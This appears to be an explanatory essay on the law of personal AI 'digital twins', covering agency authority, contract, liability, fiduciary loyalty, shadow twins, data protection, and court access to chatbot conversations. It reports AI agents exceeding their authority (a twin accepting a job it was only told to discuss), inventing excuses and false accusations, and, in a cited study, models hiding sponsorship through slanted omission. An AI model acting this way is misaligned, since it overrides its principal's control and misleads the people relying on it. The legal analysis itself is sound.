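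The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they mostly traded cheap things with colleagues. The experiment can't show how much a weaker agent would cost Ana in a salary negotiation, where the employer has more experience and perhaps a better agent. She could approve the final figure without knowing whether a better one had been possible, so she would need an outside comparison, such as what the firm pays others in the same job.

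Approval does work for mistakes that the principal can see at a glance. One agent in the market made up an excuse for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Another bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly, but he could have stopped the purchase with one look at the listing.

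## Is a person bound by what their twin does?

Suppose Ana tells her twin to ask the employer for a later start date, and the twin accepts the job instead. The email goes out from her account, in her style and under her name. Ana wants to take it back, but the employer has already turned the other candidates away. Because the twin owns nothing and nobody can sue it, the loss must fall on Ana, the employer or the company that runs the twin.

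### If the twin were a human assistant

Courts have long used agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another, to deal with human assistants who overstep. The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The principal keeps the right to give new instructions, check the work and end the arrangement. The agent owes the principal loyalty.

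An agent needs authority to bind the principal. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told or shown the agent, and it covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon and says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, though the post would have cost $75. The boss didn't mention FedEx, but the assistant probably had implied authority to use it, because the job was urgent and the boss set no price limit.

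The same test would apply if Ana told a human assistant to "sort out the job thing". A reasonable assistant would probably realise that the decision to move was still hers, and would ask her. If she had told the assistant only to request a later start date, the assistant would clearly have no authority to accept the job.

The test also separates predicting what a person will do from acting for them. Suppose Ana's diary shows that she wants the job, and her twin correctly predicts that she will accept it. Even perfect accuracy would not give the twin authority to accept for her, just as a human assistant would not gain that authority by reading the diary. Actual authority depends on what Ana has communicated to the assistant about acting for her, and lending someone a diary so that they can advise her does not give them permission to act on it.

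Apparent authority protects outsiders, who can't see the principal's private instructions. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood say it arises when a third party reasonably believes that an agent may act for the principal. Their example is a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she is allowed to order new products. Under the Restatement, the distributor's belief must also be traceable to something the principal said or did. Otherwise, agents could give themselves any power by claiming to have it. The bar's owner gave the distributor a basis for that belief by making her the manager. Ana would have given the employer a similar basis if she had let an assistant handle all her dealings with the employer and honoured everything it agreed to.

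A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards, through words or conduct. If Ana learns of the acceptance and then sends her bank details to the payroll department, she has in effect adopted it. Silence is weaker evidence of approval, but it counts for more if she knows that the employer is preparing for her arrival.

### Why the twin is a tool in law

Ana's twin is not a legal agent in this sense, because it is not a person and cannot consent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though only "at present". Some scholars disagree, pointing out that agency law already deals with agents who use their own discretion and ignore instructions, as AI systems sometimes do.

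The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, describes a problem that could arise if courts treated AI systems as agents. Principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so people who use an AI could escape liability when it behaved most unpredictably. An outsider can often claim against a human agent who oversteps, but might have nobody to claim against if the agent is software.

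Calling the twin a tool therefore makes it harder for Ana to disown what it does. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) takes this approach. Every US state except New York has adopted this model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without human review. Despite the name, the drafters' comments describe such an agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. An introductory note adds that a machine's acts bind its user even if nobody reviewed the transaction.

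The drafters had simpler machines in mind. Their examples include an online bookshop that confirms orders automatically and a carmaker whose computer orders parts within limits the carmaker set in advance. Ana never set a rule for when her twin would accept a job. However, the drafters did foresee programs that would learn from experience and change their own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition in light of such programs. Ana's twin probably meets the definition. The drafters held users responsible because a tool has no will of its own, but that reason is harder to accept for her twin than for a bookshop's order system.

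Under Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, one state's version of the model law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, including one acting for someone else, as the employer's recruiter does. The employer therefore doesn't have to prove that Ana read the acceptance.

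But the Act applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though exchanging emails about the offer would probably show that they had. It also leaves most of contract law unchanged, including the rules on whether a message counts as Ana's. A court would still have to decide whether the employer could rely on the email, and agency law would be an obvious source of guidance even though the twin is not an agent.

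If Ana approves each email before it goes out, she has reviewed it, so the twin is a writing tool like a word processor, not an electronic agent. Ana herself has accepted the job. Contracts usually bind people who sign them without reading them, so saying that she pressed "approve" out of habit would be a poor defence.

### Changing the facts

The table gives the likely results in a state that has adopted the Act, if a court reasoned by analogy with a human agent.

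| What happened | What a court would probably consider | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana limited the twin to discussing the start date, but the employer didn't know | She gave the twin her account, and the email looked like hers | The acceptance binds her |
| The employer knew about the limit | It could not reasonably believe that the twin could accept | The acceptance doesn't bind her |
| Ana set no limit and told the twin to "sort out the job thing" | The twin may have misread her, but the employer couldn't tell | The acceptance binds her |
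| An hour earlier, Ana had written that she needed until Friday to decide | The employer had reason to suspect a mistake | She can probably undo it |
| Ana found out and said nothing for three weeks while the employer arranged her move | Her conduct suggested that she approved | The acceptance binds her, even if it didn't at first |

The first two cases differ only in what the employer knew. A limit in the twin's settings may prevent the mistake, but if the limit fails, it does little to protect Ana unless she has told the employer about it. A credential that shows outsiders what the twin may do would therefore be useful legally as well as technically.

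In the United States, a binding acceptance would not force Ana to stay in the job, because most employees can resign whenever they like and courts don't order people to work. She might have to repay a signing bonus or moving costs, and the employer would be unlikely to recommend her. She would be in more trouble if the twin had also resigned from her present job or signed a lease in the new city, because she would need someone else's agreement to reverse either.

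### An error nobody had a chance to correct

The Act does excuse one kind of mistake. Under Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can avoid the consequences if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must tell the other side promptly after discovering the error. The model law also requires them to return whatever they received and not to have benefited from it. For example, Ana could use this rule if she typed 11 instead of 1 when buying train tickets online and the site charged her without showing her the order first.

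The rule doesn't seem to cover her twin's acceptance, because the twin, not Ana, made the error, and it was dealing with a human recruiter. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the rule as letting people avoid transactions made by AI agents if they had no chance to correct an error. That would be sensible, but Arizona's wording is narrower.

The wording differs between states. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* covers an error "made in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", without specifying who must have made it. If the twin pressed "accept" on the employer's automated hiring portal, and the portal had no confirmation page, Ana might avoid being bound in Nevada but not in Arizona.

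If the portal did have a confirmation page, the twin would probably have clicked through it. Such a page helps a person who has typed 11 by accident notice the wrong number, but a twin that has misunderstood its instructions will confirm the misunderstanding. The employer could argue that it had offered a chance to correct the error, even though Ana never saw the page. To give her a real chance, the twin would have to pass the question on to her.

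Where the special rule doesn't apply, Ana has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That law rarely helps when only one side was mistaken, unless the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

### Can Ana pass the bill to the provider?

Even if Ana is bound to the employer, she may have a claim against the company that runs her twin. The software can't be her legal agent, but Stern and Greenwood argue that the company might be. A court would look at how she set up the twin and what terms she accepted. If the company was her agent and exceeded its authority, it could owe her compensation. But she would have to show that it had agreed to act for her and under her control. A company that offers the same service to millions of people will say it only supplied software.

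Providers can also try to exclude liability in their terms. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all responsibility on users, and that companies can't avoid the error rule by contract. This is one reason providers add confirmation prompts, spending limits and logs.

A twin can also harm people who never dealt with it. Suppose Ana's twin explains why she wants to leave her old job by falsely telling the new employer that her manager cheats on his expenses. Kolt suggests agency law as a guide to who should pay. A principal is liable for wrongs the agent commits within its actual authority, for wrongs the principal ratifies, and for harm caused by the principal's carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent. A similar rule could make Ana liable if she had seen the twin invent accusations before and kept using it. It could also make the provider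 liable for releasing a twin it knew was prone to this.

The carelessness rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. He would assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. On both grounds, the provider would usually be liable, since it can test and change the twin, but a user could be liable if she told her twin to say whatever it took to get the job.

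Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault.

### Controlling an agent that doesn't fear being sacked

Liability gives Ana and the provider a reason to control the twin. Kolt thinks agency law and economics are useful for identifying what can go wrong. An agent usually knows things its principal doesn't and has to interpret vague instructions. It may also serve someone else's interests or pass the work on. A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal seems to consent or in an emergency. But Ana's twin might hand her salary negotiation and her private emails to another company's software within a second.

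The usual remedies don't work as well on software as on people:

- A commission motivates an estate agent, but a twin has no use for money. If engineers built it to want money of its own, they would create the conflict of interest that the commission is supposed to solve. Besides, a twin that accepts a job by mistake lacks competence, not motivation.
- Monitoring is hard when an agent works faster than anyone can follow. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they might fail in the same ways.
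- The threat of dismissal, a fine or disgrace keeps many human agents honest. Ana can delete her twin, but that threat won't make it more careful.

These objections are strongest if the law aims its incentives at the twin itself. Penalties can still work on the company behind the twin, because it does care about money and its reputation. Kolt's own proposals partly depend on this. Besides liability, he wants AI agents to carry identifiers, keep logs, and take account of people other than their users.

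Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, agree that software is not a human agent, but they are more optimistic about controlling it. The law can only forbid a human assistant to overspend, but a shop's system can make it impossible for software to do so. AI agents often buy things through an API, an interface that programs use to exchange requests, and the system behind it can check who is paying and reject an order. This is a good answer to worries about uncontrolled spending, but it helps Ana less, because a recruiter's inbox accepts whatever the twin writes.

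Desai and Riedl also compare implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make an AI pursue what people want when their instructions are incomplete. An assistant choosing a courier and an AI agent choosing a flight both have to fill gaps in their instructions. But developers mostly train models towards general qualities, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, while implied authority depends on what one principal said in one situation. A model could have all three qualities and still accept a job for someone who only wanted to move the start date.

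Their remedy is for the agent to explain its plan before it does anything irreversible. If Ana's twin told her it was about to accept the job because her diary suggested she wanted it, she could stop it. Desai and Riedl caution that such explanations may not match how the model reached its decision. That matters less here, because Ana needs to know what the twin is about to do more than she needs to know why.

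They also argue that computer scientists and Kolt have paid too little attention to third parties. If Ana could keep her twin's good bargains and disown the bad ones, no sensible employer would deal with it. So if she wants a twin that can get anything done, she benefits from a rule that sometimes binds her. Like Bonagiri and colleagues, Desai and Riedl want AI agents to identify themselves, although agency law does not require this.

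### The courts so far, and a comparison with India

The best-known ruling comes from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to pay it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024. Ana would be unwise to make the same argument about her twin, but she has little power over how it works, whereas Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and could have corrected it.

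Desai and Riedl report that in March 2026 an American court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, whose agent had been shopping on Amazon's site without disclosing that it was an AI. The order concerned access to the site, not whether an agent's purchases bind its user. But it suggests that Ana's permission may not be enough, because the other side may be entitled to refuse to deal with her twin.

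Indian law deals with the twin's email more directly. Under the Information Technology Act 2000, an electronic message counts as a person's own if it was sent by a system programmed by them, or on their behalf, to operate automatically. A court would not have to decide what authority the twin had, but it might have to decide whether a company that built one service for millions of users had programmed Ana's twin on her behalf.

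If the message did count as hers, she would probably find it harder to undo a mistake under Indian law than under American law. The Information Technology Act has no equivalent of the American error rule. Under the Indian Contract Act 1872, a mistake of fact by only one party does not by itself make a contract voidable.

### Acts that a person can't hand over

The American and Indian statutes on electronic transactions both exclude wills. Under the Uniform Probate Code, an American model law on inheritance, somebody else may sign a will for the person making it, but only in that person's conscious presence and at their direction. The helper may not decide who inherits. One good reason for this strictness is that a will takes effect after death, when the person can no longer object to a mistake or ratify it.

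Marriage rules make a similar distinction. A few American states let someone who can't attend, such as a soldier abroad, marry through a stand-in, who says the words but doesn't choose the spouse. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does not allow anyone to consent to marriage or sex, or decide how to vote, on behalf of a person who is unable to make that decision. A British voter who can't get to the polling station can appoint a proxy, but the proxy has to be another person.

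A power of attorney, a document that appoints someone to manage another person's affairs, allows much more, and may let the holder sell the person's house. But the law limits who can hold one. In England and Wales, only an adult human can hold a lasting power of attorney over someone's health and welfare, though a trust company can also hold one over property. American law lets companies serve too. A twin is neither a human nor a company. A human holder could ask a twin for advice but would remain responsible for the decision.

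Under the American Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a general grant of power over someone's finances doesn't include the power to give their property away or change who receives their life insurance, unless the document expressly grants it. Bonagiri and colleagues want a similar rule for twins, which would need separate permission before accepting contracts. That requirement could also cover resigning from a job or moving house.

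An attorney may be able to sell a person's house but not cast their vote, even though the sale usually matters more to the owner than one vote in a safe constituency. So the law does not reserve acts to the person simply because their consequences are large. Nor does it reserve them because people are good at them. A twin might well choose a better husband for Ana than she would, but marriage requires her own consent, and a good prediction of that consent cannot replace it. Raz's independence condition leaves such matters to the person.

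Ana can't send her twin to do a job, because the employer hired her, but the law allows her to let it decide whether she takes the job. If she wants to make that decision herself, she has to bar the twin from accepting jobs for her and make sure the employer knows about the limit.

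## Whom does the adviser serve, and who controls the model of a person?

A twin that Ana has barred from accepting jobs on her behalf can still steer her into one through its advice. If a human agent did this for a secret fee, she could sue. It is less clear what the company that provides the twin owes her. The company also holds a model of her that other people might want to use.

### What a human agent would owe her

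Suppose Ana hires an agent to find her a job and negotiate the terms. Under the American agency law that Cheong and colleagues summarise, the agent owes her a duty of loyalty. The agent must act only in her interest, and may serve the employer too only if everyone involved agrees. The agent also must not take secret commissions or use what she confides for other purposes, and must tell her any fact that matters to the decision. A friend who advises her informally has none of these legal duties.

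If the employer secretly paid the agent $2,000 to recruit Ana, she could claim the money, even if the job turned out well. She would not have to prove that the payment changed the advice. This makes the rule useful, because it is hard to show what an adviser would have said without the money.

### Advice with several sources

With a human agent, Ana knows whose loyalty is in question. With a twin, one company may train the underlying model, another may run it, and a third may turn it into a product, with standing instructions that Ana never sees. A jobs site supplies some of the facts, and Ana supplies her diary and the question. Each party shapes what the twin tells her. Agency law assumes two parties, a principal and an agent, but a twin involves many, an arrangement that Cheong and colleagues call "polyadic". None of the companies is clearly Ana's agent, and she has no contract with most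 of them.

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025), Christina Lee calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence on agents that are supposedly acting for their users. The developer of Ana's twin decides how it weighs evidence, which sources it searches and when it recommends a product, though not what it tells her about her sister.

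According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Lee argues that shadow principals fall outside the existing categories of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. She would keep agency law but rework duties such as loyalty to take account of these companies. A reworked duty might bar the developer from taking money to steer Ana unless she knew and agreed.

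A good objection to making a twin loyal only to its user is that it could help the user harm other people. *Agents Aren't Agents*, apparently an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, points out that developers' instructions override users' instructions partly for safety. An agent with undivided loyalty would forge a reference if Ana asked it to. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent an "AI henchman". But the loyalty of human agents has limits too, since a lawyer may not help a client commit fraud. The law could let developers restrict a twin to protect other people and still forbid them to profit from it at the user's expense.

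### A paid placement without a lie

Suppose the employer pays a recruitment site for every person who accepts a job, and the site shares the fee with the provider of Ana's twin. The twin scores each consideration by how much it bears on her decision, then shows her the top three. Because of the fee, the provider adds 0.2 to the score of every consideration that favours taking the job. The scores below are invented.

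| Consideration | Favours | Score | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pay is 20 per cent higher | Accepting | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| She was lonely for most of a year after her last move | Refusing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| She would see less of her sister | Refusing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Her present work bores her | Accepting | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| The firm trains its staff well | Accepting | 0.70 | 0.90 |

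Without the bonus, the twin tells Ana about the pay, the loneliness and her sister. With the bonus, it still mentions the pay but replaces the loneliness and her sister with the boredom and the training. Everything it tells her is true, and she could confirm it from her diary and the firm's documents. Checking the twin's reasons protects her against invented ones, but it doesn't reveal what the twin has left out.

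A provider could achieve the same effect as a programmed bonus by adding a line to the model's standing instructions. Cheong and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2026) with 23 language models. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They also promoted payday loans when instructed to. They did this through omission and slanted framing, without explicit lies. The experiment shows that models will follow such instructions, but not how often companies give them.

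Ana could ask the twin for the three best reasons to refuse, which would probably bring up the loneliness and her sister. She could also ask an adviser whose maker gains nothing from her answer. But she would have to suspect a problem before doing either. A notice saying "we earn a fee if you accept" would give her a reason for suspicion, provided it appeared beside the advice and wasn't buried in the terms of service. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that contracts can modify an agent's duties, and that providers often use their terms to limit what users can claim.

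### Should providers be fiduciaries?

A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries" because they hold large amounts of personal data, much as a financial adviser handles a client's assets. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a legal duty of loyalty, which they thought would protect people better than asking them to agree to privacy notices.

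Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company cannot easily be loyal to its users when its directors also owe duties to its shareholders and its income comes from advertisers. A statute could give users priority, since shareholders' interests don't entitle a company to break the law, but the company would still have a reason to read its duty narrowly. Their objection is strong if employers pay the twin's provider, and much weaker if Ana's subscription is its only income. A ban on payments from third parties might therefore protect her better than a general duty of loyalty.

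Cheong and colleagues add that digital platforms fit the idea badly because they serve many users with conflicting interests and rarely carry out a task for any one of them. An AI agent fits better, since Ana gives her twin a particular task and relies on it to decide how to do it. But the conflict between users remains. If the recruiter also negotiated through an agent from the same company, that company would be on both sides of the salary negotiation. A human firm in that position would need informed consent from both clients.

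Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require consumer agents to act under documented, limited and revocable permission and to keep records. These requirements alone would not prevent the paid placement, because Ana had authorised the twin to advise her.

### Models built behind a person's back

A company can also model Ana without advising her. Her current employer might use her emails and calendar to predict whether she is about to resign. This would be a shadow twin. Bonagiri and colleagues consider such models plausible because much of the necessary data is already in company databases and platform logs. They list possible uses, including personalised prices, tests of persuasion strategies and predictions about whether a worker will join a union.

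Bonagiri and colleagues argue that an accurate model of a person's weak points may be more dangerous than a poor one if the model's owner has an incentive to manipulate that person. A model of Diego, the patient in their example, could predict which messages would make him feel ashamed, which would help his therapist avoid them. A platform could use the same prediction to choose the message that exploits him most effectively.

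An accurate shadow twin can hurt the person it models in a salary negotiation. Suppose the new employer would normally offer $70,000, but Ana would accept anything from $60,000. If a shadow twin predicts this correctly, the employer offers $60,000 and she loses $10,000 a year. If it wrongly predicts $50,000, the employer offers that and she refuses. The correct prediction hurts only Ana. The error may lose her the job, but the employer also loses a candidate and so has a reason to correct it.

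Twins have predicted people's answers in new situations rather poorly, which limits this danger for now. But a manipulator doesn't need to predict everything about a person. If Ana tends to agree to things late at night, a manipulator who knows only that can send her an offer at 10 p.m. that expires at midnight. Bonagiri and colleagues therefore want regulation to depend on what a model lets its owner do to a person, regardless of the model's accuracy.

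### What Ana can demand under data-protection law

If Ana lives in the EU, her main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. It gives her several rights against the company behind a twin, whether she or someone else set the twin up.

| Right | What Ana could ask for | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Her data and what the company has recorded about her | A prediction may not exist until someone asks the model for it |
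| Correction | A change to the claim that she dislikes change | She would have to dispute an inference, and a fine-tuned model has no entry to edit |
| Erasure | Deletion of her diary and profile | The diary's influence may remain in a model already trained on it |
| Portability | A copy of her diary to give to another provider | The right covers data she provided, not what the company inferred from it |
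| Objection | An end to the use of her profile for direct marketing | For other uses, the company can argue that it has overriding reasons |

Correcting a shadow twin could even backfire. If Ana told the employer that its estimate of her lowest acceptable salary was wrong, she would improve a model the employer uses against her. She needs to have such a model deleted or to stop its use.

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Even where a contract or consent allows such a decision, the person can contest it and demand a human review. If software rejected Ana's application because a model predicted that she would leave within a year, she could probably rely on this article. She would find that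 harder if a manager read the prediction and then rejected her. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has relaxed the equivalent rule but keeps the strictest limits for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

### Does the law miss the model?

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that existing law regulates data, decisions and actions but not the claims a model makes about a person's mind, which fall between them. Diego might agree to let a clinic use his records without realising that it will simulate his reactions. The simulations might then lead his therapist to regard him as unreliable, long before anyone makes a formal decision about his treatment.

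European law covers more of this gap than their argument suggests. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling expressly includes predictions about someone's behaviour, preferences and performance at work. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. Ana would therefore very probably have the right to inspect and dispute a recorded claim that she dislikes change, although nobody collected it from her. The clinic might also have broken the law already, since it has to tell Diego what it uses his data for.

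The law can also apply before anyone makes a formal decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the same court held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By that reasoning, a prediction that Ana will resign could fall under Article 22 if her managers routinely deny promotion to people with high resignation scores.

Bonagiri and colleagues rightly raise two other problems. First, Ana can't dispute a shadow twin she doesn't know about. Companies generally have to disclose profiling, but one that breaks this rule is unlikely to tell her. Second, a model of "workers like Ana" built from other people's data gives her little to inspect until somebody applies it to her. The researchers want people to have the right to know when someone is modelling or simulating them, to contest the model's inferences, and to retire the model.

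The other problem is persuasion. A company that uses a model to choose when to approach Ana may never make a decision about her, only influence the one she makes. The EU's AI Act deals with some of these cases. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

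Neither ban fits Ana's paid placement well. She would have to show that choosing which true facts to display was manipulative, that it seriously impaired her ability to make an informed decision, that she would otherwise have refused the job, and that taking it did her significant harm. A lonely year might not count as significant harm. Her habit of agreeing to things late at night is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, though a shadow twin is good at finding individual weaknesses like this. The rule against secret commissions would be far easier to apply, because she would only have to prove the payment.

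### The British bill on digital twins

Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the UK House of Commons' science and technology committee, wants to ban companies from making digital twins of people without their explicit consent. In *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (Onwurah, 2026), she calls the practice "stealth-twinning" and says people can be "exploited, groomed, targeted and mis-sold" by digital versions of themselves.

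A backbench MP introduced the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) on 9 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a short speech in favour of a new law. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, reported the same day that the bill was unlikely to pass without government support. The bill is not law, and Parliament last updated its record of it the following morning.

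Its scope is still uncertain. According to Onwurah's press release, the definition will cover any model that includes people's preferences, which would include an ordinary film recommender. Her briefing paper, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, gives a narrower provisional definition: a representation of an individual "created to simulate human appearance and/or cognitive performance". An employer's program that only outputs Ana's lowest acceptable salary might fall outside this definition, although it could do her more harm than a chatbot that talks like her. The broader definition would cover the program, but it would also make every shop and jobs site ask for consent, and people might soon agree without reading.

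The briefing also proposes barring children under 13 from giving consent and allowing exemptions for purposes such as educational research. A consent rule like this would help most against shadow twins, but it would do little about the paid placement, since Ana agreed to have a twin. It might also raise an awkward question about her sister, whose messages are in the twin's records. If the twin can predict how her sister will react to the move, it is partly a model of someone who never agreed to it.

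### Can a court demand the conversations?

Ana may tell her twin things that she would not tell her employer, or even her sister. In the United States, several rulings in 2026 have made it risky to assume that such conversations are private. Most of the rulings concern two legal protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit.

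The best-known ruling is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), by Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out his defence, and federal agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner had also acted without instructions from his lawyers. Rakoff added that if they had told him to use Claude, the program might arguably have counted as their agent.

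In part of his reasoning, Rakoff connected confidentiality with loyalty. Quoting the legal scholar Ira Robbins, he wrote that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline. Without a loyal human adviser, Ana therefore has fewer remedies for bad advice and less protection for what she confides. Making providers fiduciaries would not automatically protect what she confides, because Rakoff's description also requires a human relationship.

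On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti in Michigan ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading material to one of them ended the protection, hardly any modern drafting would keep it. This makes sense for work product, whose purpose is to keep preparations from the other side. Nelson Mullins' *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* explains that, on this view, people lose the protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get it.

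Two state courts ruled similarly in June, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). A Texas court protected the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman involved in a lawsuit, but ordered his side to disclose the documents it had shared with ChatGPT. A New York court blocked subpoenas for the prompts and outputs of a man who was representing himself. Both are trial-court decisions, which other courts need not follow.

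They would rarely help Ana, because they protect preparation for a lawsuit and she is asking for career advice. Suppose she stays in her present job, loses it six months later and sues for lost earnings. Her employer could demand the conversations in which she told the twin that she was bored and planned to leave. A court could order her to produce a paper diary too, but a twin adds its own inferences to the record. The employer's lawyers might quote the twin's inference that she had already decided to leave, even if she never wrote that.

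If Ana ran the twin on her own laptop, she would keep the conversations away from a provider, but a court could still order her to hand them over. Deleting conversations may not keep them out of court either. Bradbury (2026) reports in *Your AI chats could be used in court* that a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations for a copyright case, including ones it had agreed to delete at users' request under European and Californian privacy law. If Ana deleted conversations after a dispute had begun, a court might also penalise her for destroying evidence.

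Such demands seem to be rare but increasing. Bradbury reports that The Washington Post found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, and that OpenAI disclosed the content of more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is a tiny fraction of its users, but OpenAI's count leaves out cases like Ana's lawsuit, in which the user would have to hand over the logs herself.

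Two more rulings followed in the first week of December 2026. On 2 December a magistrate judge in Kansas ruled in a trademark dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), Tillman had let an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account read Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the agent access broke a court order, which required written safeguards first. Ana's employment contract may not have a clause about AI, as the order did, but she should still be careful about letting her twin search a folder that contains her employer's documents.

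The next day, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. The case was unusual because the user was dead, much of the material was already public, and nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. A living user such as Ana could object in person, and a judge would have to weigh her privacy against the other side's need for the conversations.

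## May a twin speak for a patient who cannot decide?

Suppose a road accident leaves Ana in a coma before she has answered the employer. Her doctors think she is unlikely to wake, and they ask her sister whether to keep her on a ventilator. The twin can't improve Ana's judgment while she is in a coma. It can only give other people a prediction of what she would have wanted, and she can't correct it.

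### What her sister has to predict

Doctors first look for an advance directive, a document in which a person says which treatments they would accept or refuse if they became unable to decide. Most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises. In either case, the decision passes to a surrogate, usually a close relative. In many countries the surrogate must use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question, what the patient would choose, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Under the main alternative, the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient.

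Relatives are rather poor at predicting what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a 2006 review of 16 studies in which researchers asked patients what they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin. A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

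Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand may not help surrogates predict them much better. One 1994 study in the dementia review linked such conversations to better predictions, but the 2006 review found no benefit. According to *I Wish I Knew*, these conversations seem mainly to make surrogates say "I don't know" less often.

Even a high score can mean little if most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96 per cent were right. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have scored 97.5 per cent. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

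κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if surrogates had said yes and no just as often but at random. With pₒ = 0.96 and pₑ = 0.975² + 0.025² = 0.951, kappa is only 0.18, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was no higher in the other three scenarios.

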